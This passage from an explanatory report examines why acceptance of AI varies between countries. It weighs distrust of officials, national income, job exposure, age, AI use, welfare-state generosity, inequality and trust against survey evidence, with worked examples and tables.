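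The researchers then told 369 other people that the human decision-maker was biased in decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. When the bias was in the participants' favour, 63% chose the human, but when it was against them, only 19% did. When they didn't know whether the bias would help or hurt them, 37% chose the human and 63% the AI. So knowing that the decision-maker is biased can be enough to make people prefer AI, even if they don't expect to be treated badly themselves.

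This is strong evidence that substitution can happen, because the researchers changed only what participants knew about the human. It is weaker evidence about how often it happens in real life, because participants read that the software had no preference for any race, gender, age or social class, and people using a real system have no such assurance.

Corruption is probably the most common reason to prefer a machine to an official. Gur and colleagues cite research finding that people in highly corrupt countries support AI decision-making more than people elsewhere. They also describe a study of medicine in which people who trusted the medical system trusted a human doctor more than AI, while people who distrusted the system had no preference between the two.

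A general distrust of other people may have a similar effect. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied how people respond when AI decides which online posts break the rules. According to Penn State, where Sundar is a professor, people with less trust in other humans had more trust in the AI's decisions, apparently because they thought machines were accurate and free from ideological bias. Experienced users of technology trusted the AI less because they believed machines miss nuances of human language. If this holds for other uses of AI, the tendency to trust AI in place of people may weaken as people become more familiar with the technology.

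Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) found something similar in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*. They asked Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations, from finding out a date to wanting revenge on someone. Students with less trust in priests, other adults and their peers were more likely to choose AI. But there were only 55 students, all from one university and mostly women, so the result adds little to the case for substitution.

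The Israeli study tests substitution in national politics. People in the centre and on the left were more supportive of AI in government than people on the right. They also rated their warmth towards the government at 12 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 on the right. Within the centre-left group, people who felt less able to influence politics supported AI more. Both findings suggest that some people saw AI as a check on politicians they could not control.

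However, people on the centre and left were also more open to new technology in general, which could explain their support even if distrust of the government played no part. After adjustment for other attitudes, coldness towards the government did not predict support for AI within either political group. The pattern might also reverse under a left-wing government. *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated* (Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina, 2025) describes a symmetrical partisan bias in how liberals and conservatives respond to AI policy advisers.

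Broader surveys count against substitution as a general rule. Rice and Wu found that people who distrust institutions were less favourable to AI in most of the economies they studied, when they should be more favourable if substitution were the main influence on their views. The type of question probably explains much of the conflict between this result and that of Claudy and colleagues, who asked people to choose between AI and a particular human who might be biased. A general question about AI and society doesn't invite that comparison.

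People who prefer AI to officials they distrust must also believe that the AI is independent of those officials. Transparency International's *Bribes for bias* argues that this belief can be false, because corrupt officials or companies can manipulate the software that awards public contracts or detects fraud. It notes that a corrupted algorithm could affect millions of people, while a bribed official might affect 100. Someone applying for a building permit therefore has little reason to prefer software to a dishonest clerk if the clerk's boss runs the software.

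His answer may depend on whom he distrusts. If he distrusts local clerks but trusts the national government, he has two reasons to accept software run by the national government. It replaces the clerk (substitution), and he expects the government to control it properly (trust transfer). This combination could be common in countries where people trust their leaders but not each other, and it would produce both national patterns, with more acceptance where democracy is weak and more trust in AI where interpersonal trust is low. An experiment could separate the two influences by telling some people that the clerk is honest and others that he is corrupt, and by independently varying whether the town or the national government runs the software.

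## National income, experience of AI and expected gains

Many of the less democratic countries where AI is popular are also poorer than the countries where people are wary of it. Income may therefore explain their enthusiasm better than politics or trust does. People in poorer countries could expect to gain more from AI, or could have less to lose.

### How acceptance varies with income

The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, compared gross domestic product per person, adjusted for local prices, with the Ipsos results in Stanford's 2025 AI Index. In every country below about $36,000 per person, roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. The most cautious countries were richer ones, including the United States, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland.

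Some rich countries are optimistic about AI too. The Economics Observatory names Singapore, and South Korea is another, since it is well above $36,000 and its people are among the most favourable to AI. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, Gillespie and colleagues name six emerging economies where use, trust and acceptance are consistently high: China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But the World Bank classes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as high-income countries, and the Emirates are richer than most of Europe. So the gap between "emerging" and "advanced" economies is not purely one between poor and rich.

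Online panels may partly explain why no countries below $36,000 appear wary, because they miss many of the less enthusiastic people in poorer countries. Pew's polls do include a wary middle-income country, Brazil. According to a Russian news report on the 2026 poll, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), 52% of Brazilians are mainly concerned about AI, the same share as in the United States.

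The clearest income gap in that poll is about jobs. Lippert and colleagues at Pew asked people in 37 countries whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% were not sure. The share expecting fewer was higher in seven high-income countries: 76% in Australia and South Korea, 71% in the United States, 68% in Greece, 61% in Canada and Britain, and 60% in France.

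Part of this gap comes from people without a firm opinion. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was a more common answer than "fewer jobs". But uncertainty can't explain the result in Nigeria, the only country where slightly more people expected job growth (27%) than job loss (26%). Among Nigerians who expected the number of jobs to change, about half expected growth, while the median figures imply that about one in six did elsewhere (9 ÷ 55).

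The Economics Observatory also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic effects. This supports the income pattern with a different survey, but the sample of countries is small, and development usually covers factors such as education and health as well as income.

The study proposes three reasons for the pattern, all hard to test. First, AI could modernise industries and make up for missing skills in poorer countries, while workers in richer countries worry more about losing their jobs to it. Second, workers in richer countries have more experience of information technology and may know more about its dangers. Third, generative AI, which produces text and images, automates service work, and this work is more common in richer countries.

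### AI where doctors and teachers are scarce

People probably judge AI against the help they would otherwise get. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice about a fever 75% of the time. A woman in Oslo can see a doctor who is right 90% of the time, so the chatbot would be a poor replacement. But it would be a big improvement for a man in a remote village who can ask only a shopkeeper, who is right half the time. This differs from substitution, because the villager would use the chatbot for lack of a doctor, not out of distrust of doctors.

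Poorer countries have shortages that AI might ease. In a World Bank study, *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025) note that around 70% of children in these countries can't read and understand a simple text by age 10. A cheap AI tutor would be worth more to them than to most children in Denmark.

But the people who need such help most are often the least able to use it. In low-income countries, fewer than half of people have electricity and only 27% use the internet. Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025) describes a United Nations survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries. In the surveyed countries with low or medium human development, 14.4% had used AI for health, education or work in the previous month. Most people there who hope that AI will make up for missing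 doctors and teachers are therefore judging it by what they expect rather than by experience.

Comparisons within countries don't support this explanation either. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with higher incomes and university degrees were more accepting of AI. If scarcity made people accept AI, we would expect those with the worst access to clinics and schools to be the most accepting. But poorer people may know less about what AI can do, which would hide an effect of scarcity. A much better test would be a survey that recorded how far people live from a clinic and asked whether they would take medical advice from AI.

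### Jobs exposed to AI

A second possibility is that people in rich countries are warier because AI can do more of their work. Demombynes and colleagues measured how exposed jobs are to AI, using labour surveys covering about 3 million workers in 25 countries. Their index compares what AI applications can do with the abilities each occupation requires. On its scale from 0 to 100, dancers score 0, bus drivers about 50 and financial managers 100.

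| Countries | Average exposure of workers to AI |
|---|---|
| United States | 62 |
| Upper-middle-income | 49 |
| Lower-middle-income | 44 |
| Low-income | 37 |

They also cite International Monetary Fund research that puts the share of jobs affected by AI at up to 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. The index may understate the true difference because it is based on the assumption that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere as in the United States. An accountant in a small town in Tanzania probably does more by hand than one in Chicago.

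Exposure doesn't mean job loss, though. A financial manager with a score of 100 might be replaced by AI or might get twice as much done with it, and the score would be the same either way. In one earlier study that Demombynes and colleagues discuss, differences between countries shrank once the researchers accounted for how much AI would complement workers. The World Bank sample has only two high-income countries, the United States and Chile, so it provides little evidence on why rich countries differ from each other.

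The countries with the most exposed workers are also those where most people expect job losses, so exposure fits views about jobs fairly well. It fits acceptance of AI much less well. Within countries, educated workers have the most exposed jobs, yet university graduates are more accepting of AI than others. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* reports that, in a 2023 poll, workers in Southeast Asia were the most likely to expect AI to disrupt their work and workers in Northern Europe the least likely, with differences of up to 50 percentage points. Yet optimism about AI was much higher in the Global South than in high-income countries.

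In both South Korea and Australia, 76% of people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the two countries differ in how concerned they are about AI. 53% of Australians are mainly concerned about AI in daily life, the highest share in Pew's 2026 poll, whereas АПН lists South Korea among the few countries where excited people outnumber concerned ones. TechSpot names only Israel, perhaps because South Korea's lead is too small to be statistically significant. Either way, a public can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without being hostile to it. How much losing a job would hurt may matter more, and that depends partly on public benefits.

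### Past growth and expected gains

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers greater relative benefits in emerging economies, where people may see it as a way to speed up economic progress. People who have seen living standards rise quickly may also expect new technology to bring further gains. If incomes grow by 5% a year, they double in about 14 years, so a 40-year-old has seen them double almost three times. At 1% a year, incomes rise by only about half in 40 years.

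There is decent evidence that people in poorer countries expect to gain from AI. GZERO Media links optimism in developing countries to hopes that AI will help the economy. HODL FM, a news site, describes an Anthropic study based on conversations with more than 80,000 people in 159 countries who use Claude, the company's AI system. Users were interested in AI mainly because they expected economic benefits, and those in emerging economies were more optimistic than those in Western regions.

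Past growth explains these hopes less convincingly. It fits Vietnam, India and South Korea, which went from poverty to wealth within two generations. But income per person in Nigeria and Brazil has grown little since the mid-2010s, and both were among the four most optimistic countries in the poll that GZERO Media describes. Australia went almost 30 years without a recession before the pandemic, yet its people are among the most worried about AI.

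Expected gains are also a rather shallow explanation, because someone who believes AI will make the country richer has already judged its effects favourably, which is part of what acceptance means. It is harder to explain why Nigerians expect these gains more often than Canadians do.

### Younger populations

Poorer countries usually have younger populations, and younger people tend to be less worried about AI. The Economics Observatory notes that in every country in Pew's 2025 survey, adults aged 50 and over were more likely to be mainly concerned than those aged 18 to 34. The figures were 46% and 31% in Britain, and 59% and 18% in Greece.

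Comparing two hypothetical countries that differ only in age gives a rough estimate of how much age affects overall concern. People over 50 make up half of the adults in one country and a quarter in the other, where people under 35 make up the difference. If the age gap in concern is 15 points, as in Britain, overall concern will be about 4 points lower in the younger country (0.25 × 15). If the gap is 41 points, as in Greece, it will be about 10 points lower.

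In Pew's 2025 survey, concern was on average only 3 points lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones, a difference that age alone could explain. Age alone could not explain the 24-point gap in excitement in the Ipsos poll, and the gap in trust and acceptance in the Melbourne/KPMG survey remains after adjusting for age and education.

Age also poorly explains concern about AI in some individual countries. South Korea has one of the world's oldest populations but very low concern. Americans are younger on average than Germans but much more concerned.

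Young people are also becoming more worried about AI. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. They used to be less pessimistic than people aged 30 to 64, but the difference has disappeared. АПН reports that the recent growth in concern about AI in daily life has come mainly from the young, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Older people are still more concerned overall, but if this trend continues, having a young population will do less to make a country accept AI.

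### Use and training

People who often use AI may grow comfortable with it. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, 80% of people in emerging economies said they regularly used AI, compared with 58% in advanced ones. About half had received some training in AI, compared with a third in advanced economies, and three-quarters believed they could use it effectively, compared with half.

Other evidence, by contrast, links higher national income and development to greater use of AI. In the United Nations survey, 14.4% of people in countries with low and medium human development had recently used AI for health, education or work, compared with 23.6% in those with high development. Tech Brew notes that people in higher-income countries use AI more, but those in the richest countries may trust it less. A World Bank analysis republished by eTrade for all, an international partnership on digital trade, found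 that AI use is concentrated in high-income countries and about four times lower in middle-income ones. Awareness of AI is also higher in richer countries. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* cites Pew's 2025 survey, in which roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

The conflict most likely arises because the Melbourne/KPMG survey reached keen internet users in emerging economies. If only half of a country's adults resemble its online sample, and nobody else uses AI, then 80% regular use in the sample means 40% in the country, well below the 58% in advanced economies. In that case, greater use may help explain acceptance of AI within the sample but can't explain it across the whole country.

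Even among internet users, it isn't clear whether using AI leads people to approve of it or approval leads them to use it. A teacher who saves an hour a day with AI may come to like it, and someone who already likes new technology will try AI sooner. Youth and education may also lead people both to use AI and to approve of it. A single survey would find the same link between use and approval in each case. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by offering free AI training to a random half of the participants and asking everyone for their views six months later.

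Changes over time give a weaker test. If familiarity reliably produced acceptance, people should become more favourable as they learn about AI. Lippert reports that awareness has grown since the earlier survey, but so has concern in some places. Bad news about AI could have offset a real increase in acceptance from familiarity, so this doesn't show that using AI makes people less favourable.

Many AI users in rich countries are not enthusiasts. The Economics Observatory cites a survey in which 55% of American adults used AI tools. In a 2025 Pew survey, only 10% of American adults said they were more excited than concerned about AI. Even if all of that 10% used AI, at least 45 of every 55 users, or about 82%, were not mainly excited. They may have been equally excited and concerned, so the figures don't show that most users were mainly worried. The 82% is approximate because the two surveys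 used different samples.

The Anthropic study compares Claude users with each other, so a lack of experience can't be why people in Western regions were less optimistic. But Claude users in poor countries are probably less typical of their country's population, and keener on technology, than users in the United States. That would exaggerate the difference in optimism between regions.

### Differences between rich countries

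Income leaves much of the variation in acceptance of AI unexplained, because acceptance differs so much among rich countries such as the United States, Germany and South Korea, which all have incomes far above $36,000 per person.

| Measure | United States | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025: more concerned than excited | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| Ipsos 2026: AI products make me nervous | 64% | 41% | 40% |
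| Ipsos 2026: AI products make me excited | 33% | 37% | 74% |
| Ipsos 2026: more benefits than drawbacks | 38% | 37% | 67% |

The 34-point gap in concern between the United States and South Korea is more than ten times the average gap between high- and middle-income countries in the same survey. Income may not explain the higher concern in the United States, even though it is richer than South Korea and Germany. Americans and Germans differ by only one point on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and South Koreans are 30 points more favourable than Germans, although Germany is much closer in income to South Korea than to India.

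Americans' wariness extends beyond AI. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) asked workers in several countries how automation and new technologies affected their jobs, including their pay, safety and job security. Workers were broadly positive in every country, but Americans were the most pessimistic. The researchers found this surprising because Americans have historically been optimistic about innovation.

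"Western" may describe the wary countries better than "rich". Diego-Rosell reports high worry in Western countries in Gallup's 2026 poll, and the most enthusiastic rich countries are mostly in Asia, including Singapore, South Korea and the Gulf states. The pattern is loose, since excitement is also low in Japan. It doesn't identify a cause either, because Western countries also share other traits, such as long experience of democracy, similar news media and slower growth than most of Asia.

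### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Rich countries tend to be older and more democratic than poor ones, and people in them often trust each other more. When such characteristics vary together, a comparison of countries contains little information about the effect of each. The problem can be written as an equation for the uncertainty in an estimate of income's effect:

variance of the estimate = unexplained variance in acceptance ÷ (number of countries × variance of income × (1 − R²))

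Here R² is the share of the variation in income that the other characteristics predict. If democracy, age and trust together predict 80% of that variation, only 20% remains for estimating the separate effect of income. A study of 37 countries is then about as precise as a study of seven countries where the characteristics are unrelated (37 × 0.2 = 7.4). Surveying more people in each country would hardly help, because the study would still cover only 37 countries.

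Estimates therefore depend heavily on the few countries that break the usual pattern. Singapore is rich, less democratic than most rich countries, and trusting, so its enthusiasm for AI counts against the income explanation but fits the democracy and trust explanations. South Korea is rich and democratic, with an old population and only average trust in its ability to regulate AI, so its enthusiasm counts against all four explanations. A study that leaves out one of these countries could reach a noticeably different conclusion.

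Adjusting for age and jobs exposed to AI can also remove part of income's effect. As countries grow richer, people usually have fewer children and live longer, so the population ages, and more people move into office jobs that AI can affect. But a researcher who wants to know whether trust matters among equally rich countries needs to adjust for income.

Institutional trust should be easier to separate from income than democracy is, because it varies widely among fairly rich countries, such as Slovakia and Switzerland, and can change quickly, as it did in Iceland between 2023 and 2025. A country's age structure and income per person change much less in that time. Asking the same questions about AI before and after such a shift would therefore show whether acceptance changes with trust.

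## Inequality and the welfare state

Someone who would receive good benefits and soon find another job after losing theirs to AI has less to fear from it than someone who would quickly fall behind on the rent. Countries with similar incomes differ a lot in how well they protect people who lose work and in how evenly they share income. These differences might therefore explain why some rich countries are much warier of AI than others, which national income can't explain.

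### The insurance argument

Welfare-state generosity is how well public benefits and services protect people who lose income or work. According to the insurance argument, people have less reason to fear technology that may take their jobs when this protection is stronger.

Suppose a bookkeeper who earns $3,000 a month thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will put her out of work for a year. Losing the job would cost her $7,200 if benefits replace 80% of her pay and $25,200 if they replace 30%, so her expected loss is $720 or $2,520. If she also expects AI to bring her $1,500 through cheaper services and higher pay, she would expect to gain $780 overall with the higher benefits and lose $1,020 with the lower ones.

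Benefits reduce the harm of losing a job but not the chance of losing it. Denmark's "flexicurity" system, for example, lets firms hire and fire easily but supports people well between jobs. If the insurance argument is right, people in generous welfare states should worry less about AI taking jobs, even if they think it just as likely to happen. Surveys that ask about worry therefore test the argument better than surveys that ask only about likelihood.

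In *Embedding technological transformation* (*European Political Science Review*), Lim (2020) examines how welfare states shape people's attitudes to technology and how those attitudes shape welfare states in turn. Social protection could make people more tolerant of rapid technological change. But if attitudes also shape welfare states, a link between generous welfare and favourable attitudes doesn't show which came first. The data come from the early 2010s and concern technology in general, so they are weak evidence of current views of AI.

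An early test found little support for this argument. Shoss and Ciarlante (2022), in *Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?*, describe a 2017 study by Dekker and colleagues in which differences between countries accounted for about 10% of the variation in fear of robots. The strength of a country's safety net did not consistently predict that fear, and most of the results were not statistically significant.

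One reason may be that two countries can spend the same amount on benefits but protect workers very differently. Suppose one country pays unemployed people 60% of their former earnings, while another pays everyone $1,000 a month. Someone who earned $2,000 a month would get $1,200 in the first country and $1,000 in the second. Someone who earned $6,000 would get $3,600 in the first but only $1,000 in the second.

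Funke's *Economic Insecurity in the Industry 4.0* compared earnings-related and flat-rate benefit systems, using benefit data from 15 welfare states and answers from more than 40,000 people. Where benefits depended on past earnings, people entitled to more were significantly less likely to see automation as a threat to their economic security. Fear of automation was generally higher in flat-rate systems, particularly among high earners, even when their occupations faced fairly little risk.

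This is the best evidence for the insurance argument, because Funke measured the benefits households could receive and allowed for the risk to each occupation. It might also help explain why people in Britain and Australia, which pay flat-rate benefits, are wary of AI. But Americans and Canadians, whose unemployment benefits depend on past earnings, are just as wary. With only 15 countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of flat-rate benefits from the effects of anything else the countries paying them have in common.

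### Who expects to gain

A similar argument is that people in unequal countries expect the gains from AI to go to others. In a hypothetical example, two countries have ten workers each, and AI adds $30,000 to each country's total income. Every worker also faces a 5% chance of losing a $30,000 job, an expected loss of $1,500.

- In the equal country, each worker gains $3,000 and comes out $1,500 ahead.
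- In the unequal country, one worker gains $21,000 and the other nine gain $1,000 each. Those nine end up $500 behind.

AI makes both countries richer by the same amount, but nine out of ten people in the unequal one have reason to oppose it.

Inequality could also make people more afraid of losing their place in society. Shoss and Ciarlante draw on research suggesting that a fall in status has worse consequences in an unequal society, so people watch more closely for threats to their status. Work gives people much of their status as well as their income, so technology that disrupts work threatens both.

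Shoss and Ciarlante tested whether inequality makes people see technology as a threat by comparing the Gini coefficient with answers to a 2017 Eurobarometer survey, a regular European Union opinion poll. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 1 (one person has all the income). The data covered more than 13,000 people in 28 countries, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World.

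People in countries with higher Gini coefficients were more likely to see robots and AI as a threat to jobs in general. The link remained after adjustment for age and other personal characteristics, technology skills, and whether people thought their own job was at risk, so workers' fears for their own jobs do not fully explain it. Shoss and Ciarlante found a similar link with a broader measure that also covers inequality in education and life expectancy, and with people's own views of inequality in their country.

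Europe's more equal countries have a lot else in common, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of equality. TRT World reports that people in the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland viewed robots more positively than people in Greece and Spain. The four northern countries were also richer and had more generous welfare states, while Greece and Spain had the highest unemployment in the European Union in 2017. Where about a fifth of workers can't find a job, as in Greece at the time, people may fear any technology that could take more jobs, however equal incomes are.

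The result may not apply to poorer countries either. Shoss and Ciarlante note that people in developing countries may see inequality as a sign that they can move up. If so, they might expect to benefit from AI even if most of their neighbours don't.

### Newer evidence on fear for jobs

The International Social Survey Programme's question about AI and jobs suits the insurance argument well because it measures worry and not just perceived likelihood. Bautista and colleagues found that 68% of Americans were worried, compared with 43% of people in Finland and 82% in the Philippines. Finland has the most generous welfare state and the most equal incomes of the three, so by both arguments its people should worry least. Income alone would not explain why Finns worry less than Americans, who are richer.

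Other countries in the survey fit this pattern less well. Worry was also low in Lithuania, which has one of the widest income gaps in the European Union, and high in Greece, where incomes are more equal.

In the OECD's 2024 *Risks that Matter* survey, more than 27,000 people in 27 countries rated how likely it was that an AI tool would take their job or job opportunities within five years. Among those who gave a definite answer, more than half in Turkey and South Korea thought this likely, compared with about 20% in Estonia and Austria. Turkey and South Korea spend little on social protection by OECD standards, while Austria spends heavily, which fits the insurance argument. Estonia doesn't fit, because it spends far less than Austria but its people are no more afraid.

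A spring 2025 survey of more than 11,000 adults, led by Florian Stoeckel, found similar social divides in eight countries with quite different welfare systems: Austria, Britain, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. On average, a third of people saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, a third as an opportunity, and a third as both. According to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*, people who identified as working class, people over 30 and people who did not use AI were more likely to feel threatened. In Britain, 58% of working-class people saw AI as a threat, compared with 32% of middle- and upper-class people.

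These similar divides within countries count against one version of the insurance argument. If benefits protect the people with most to lose, the gap between secure and insecure workers should be much smaller in generous welfare states. But welfare states could still affect the overall level of fear. If a welfare state reduced the share of people who are afraid by 10 percentage points in every group, the gaps between groups would stay the same.

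The published levels don't clearly support the argument either. Among people who did not use generative AI, 48% saw it as a threat in Britain and 29% in Hungary. Among users, the figures were 21% and 16%. Hungarians were less likely to see it as a threat in both groups, although Hungary pays unemployment benefit for at most three months, one of the shortest periods in Europe. The survey left out the Nordic countries, the welfare states where the argument should apply most strongly.

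*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, Denmark, India and the United States. More in Common conducted it in June and July 2026 with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Danes were the least afraid that AI would replace them in their own job, and their expectations of its effect on the national economy were positive on balance (+24). In Britain, the balance of opinion on AI's effect on jobs was −36, and only 14% expected its economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. This last result fits the argument about unequal gains, though it could also reflect Britons' general pessimism about their economy.

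Differences in occupation explain very little of the contrast between Denmark and the United States. Across the four countries, white-collar workers were about 12 percentage points more likely than manual and service workers to think AI might replace them. The share of white-collar workers was only 6 points lower in the Danish sample than in the American one, which would reduce the share of Danes who think this by less than 1 point (0.06 × 12).

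The comparison with India is less reliable. In India, 27% of respondents named AI-enabled automation as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade, but 77% of the sample were graduates, far more than in the workforce as a whole. Denmark is also the only one of the four countries with a very generous welfare state. Danes may be unafraid for other reasons, such as a strong job market.

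Fear of job losses from AI can also change faster than welfare states do. According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), the share of Americans who expect AI to mean fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The American safety net did not change enough in those two years to explain the rise, though it could still affect how strongly people react to new developments in AI.

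### What benefits can't replace

If existing benefits reassure people, those who fear AI should have less reason to demand more benefits in countries where the welfare state is already generous. The OECD survey, which asked whether people supported four ways of dealing with technological change, is consistent with this. The table shows approximate levels of support, adjusted for age, sex, education, income and type of work contract.

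| Policy | Support among people who fear AI will take their job | Support among people who don't | Is support among fearful people lower where social spending is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot taxes | 60% | 47% | No |
| Basic income | 55% | 50% | Yes |
| Unemployment benefits | Nearly 50% | Slightly lower | Yes |
| Adult training | 53% | Over 60% | Yes, but less so |

In countries with higher social spending, people who feared AI were less likely to support expanding unemployment benefits or introducing a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They may have already felt well protected, or they may have thought that taxes were high enough. If taxes were the reason, the finding would not show whether benefits had calmed their fear. Social spending is also a rough measure of protection, because it includes pensions and health care as well as support for the unemployed.

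Robot taxes were the exception, because support for them was high among fearful people whatever their country spent. A robot tax makes replacing workers more expensive, which helps people keep their jobs. Benefits replace only lost income, so even people with good benefits may want to keep their jobs.

Jacobs describes what someone loses when AI takes their job with an equation, which in simplified form is:

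loss = α(M − T) + (N_work − N_no work)

M is the person's pay, T is what the state pays them once they are out of work, and α is how much they value each extra unit of income. N_work is the value they get from work apart from pay, such as purpose, company and status, and N_no work is how much of that value they could find without the job. If the state replaces all their pay, M − T is zero, but they still lose whatever non-monetary value they can't find elsewhere.

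Jacobs asked workers how much guaranteed income, as a share of their current pay, they would need to leave their job voluntarily. About 75% would leave for their full pay or less, but 20% would not leave even for 120%. This last share was about 18% in both Denmark and the United States, so it did not depend much on the welfare state.

Of the Americans Jacobs could classify, 38% valued work mainly for pay and benefits, compared with 19% of Danes. Across the four countries, people with this view of work were the most anxious about AI's effects on society. That fits the insurance argument, because people who depend on a job for pay and benefits have more to fear where public protection is weak. But people with worse jobs may also care more about pay, so Jacobs's results don't show that the safety net is responsible.

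### The Nordic countries

The Nordic countries have generous benefits and fairly equal incomes, so people there should be relatively relaxed about AI and jobs, and they mostly seem to be. Finland ranked near the bottom for job worry in the international survey, and Danes were the least afraid of the people in Jacobs's four countries. A survey of engineers and other technical professionals by the Association of Nordic Engineers (2025) found that very few felt AI threatened their jobs. But the respondents were skilled union members, who may find new work easily whatever benefits their country pays.

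Some people may also be calm because AI has not yet changed their work much. In the same survey, 19% of members of one Finnish union said AI had made them more productive, compared with 57% of members of the Danish union. If Finnish workers see little sign that AI can do their jobs, they have little reason to fear it, even without welfare benefits. This explanation fits the Danes less well, although only 223 of them took part.

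Nordic people have little fear of losing their jobs to AI, but many are still uncomfortable with it. In 2025, Norwegians and Icelanders were among the people most sceptical of their governments' use of AI. Nordic Labour Journal's *Three in four young people in the Nordics use AI* reports that, in a survey of just over 12,000 people across the five Nordic countries, many people of all ages worried about AI's impact on society. Unemployment benefits can't protect people from false news stories or data leaks, so we shouldn't expect them to remove these worries.

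Evidence from outside the Nordic countries also suggests that fear for jobs and general concern about AI are fairly separate. South Koreans are among the most likely to think AI will take their own job, but among the least concerned about AI in daily life. France has one of the highest levels of social spending in the world, yet *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) cites a European study in which attitudes to AI were least positive in France and most positive in Finland and Poland.

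Jacobs found, however, that British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while Danish workers thought it would be worse for themselves than for society. So Danes' calm extends beyond their own jobs. But the measure of harm to society averaged answers about the number of jobs, the quality of jobs, the national economy, politics and the country as a whole. Three of these five topics are economic, and none specifically concerns privacy, fairness or false information, so Danes could expect little harm on this measure and still worry about those issues.

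How much a welfare state could raise acceptance of AI depends on how strongly fear of job loss affects acceptance, and researchers disagree about the strength of that effect. Shoss and Ciarlante cite an analysis of the 2017 Eurobarometer in which people who saw robots and AI as a threat to jobs were less accepting of these technologies. Cremaschi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which anxiety about losing a job to AI was common but did not strongly predict acceptance.

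Welfare states probably reduce fear about work, but their effect on acceptance of AI in general is likely to be small, even if that fear and acceptance are fairly strongly linked. Suppose better benefits reduced the share of Americans who worry about jobs from 68% to Finland's 43%, and worried people were 20 percentage points less likely than others to accept AI. Acceptance would then rise by only 5 points (0.25 × 20).

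### Trust as a link in the chain

Welfare states could also affect acceptance of AI through trust. If a benefits office has treated people fairly and paid them on time, they may come to trust public institutions, and may then expect them to handle AI well. Equality could also build trust if people in more equal countries are less likely to think the government serves only the rich.

If so, trust is a link in the chain between the welfare state and acceptance, and the total effect has two parts:

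total effect = direct effect + (effect of generosity on trust × effect of trust on acceptance)

Suppose a more generous welfare state raises average trust by 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, and each point of trust raises acceptance of AI by 2 percentage points. Suppose generosity also raises acceptance directly by 1 percentage point, because people are less afraid of losing their jobs. The total effect is 3 percentage points (1 + 1 × 2). A researcher who compares countries with equal levels of trust will find only the direct effect of 1 percentage point, and may wrongly conclude that welfare states hardly matter.

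The right adjustment therefore depends on the question. A researcher estimating the full effect of welfare states should not adjust for trust, because doing so removes the part of the effect that works through trust. To estimate the effect of trust, the researcher should adjust for how generous benefits are, because otherwise the estimate will include the direct effect of benefits. This is harder if trust also helps to create welfare states, for example by making people more willing to pay high taxes. Trust is then both a cause and a result of generous benefits, and a single survey can't separate the two.

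Welfare generosity seems only weakly linked to trust in national governments. In the OECD's 2025 trust survey, majorities trusted the national government in Mexico and South Korea, which spend little on social protection, but not in Finland. Generosity may be more closely linked to trust in the civil service, because civil servants run many of the services people use. This trust is highest in Finland and Iceland. But Icelanders are sceptical of government AI, so trusting the civil service doesn't guarantee acceptance.

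The better evidence on inequality concerns interpersonal trust. Shoss and Ciarlante cite an analysis of a 2007 European survey in which people in more unequal countries trusted each other less and saw more conflict between social groups, including managers and workers. But people tend to trust AI more in countries where they trust each other less. If both links are causal, inequality would raise trust in AI by lowering interpersonal trust, although it also makes people more afraid for jobs. However, differences in democracy may explain the link between low interpersonal trust and trust in AI, so inequality may not have this effect.

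Research in Latin America, one of the world's most unequal regions, suggests that trust is not the main influence on fear for jobs. Cremaschi and colleagues analysed answers from 48,403 people in 16 countries between 2017 and 2023, of whom 63% agreed with statements that AI or robots would take jobs. The statements were about jobs in general in 2017 but about people's own jobs by 2020. The researchers tested many possible predictors of this fear, including trust in other people, the government, parliament and the courts, and found that education and political orientation were the most consistent. Trust could still matter somewhat, because the method can leave out characteristics that improve predictions only slightly.

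Even if generous welfare states create trust, that trust probably changes opinions of AI very little, because people who trust their government are only slightly more confident in its use of AI than similar people who don't.

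## Testing the explanations against each other

Trust, democracy, income and inequality are each correlated with acceptance of AI in some comparisons, but they are also correlated with each other. An explanation that looks strong alone may therefore look weak when tested alongside its rivals. Flanders and Nungsari did the broadest such test on individuals, using a statistical model that included most of the topics in the World Values Survey. There is much less evidence about countries, and the comparison of 12 countries below illustrates how little it can settle.

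### Predicting one opinion from hundreds of others

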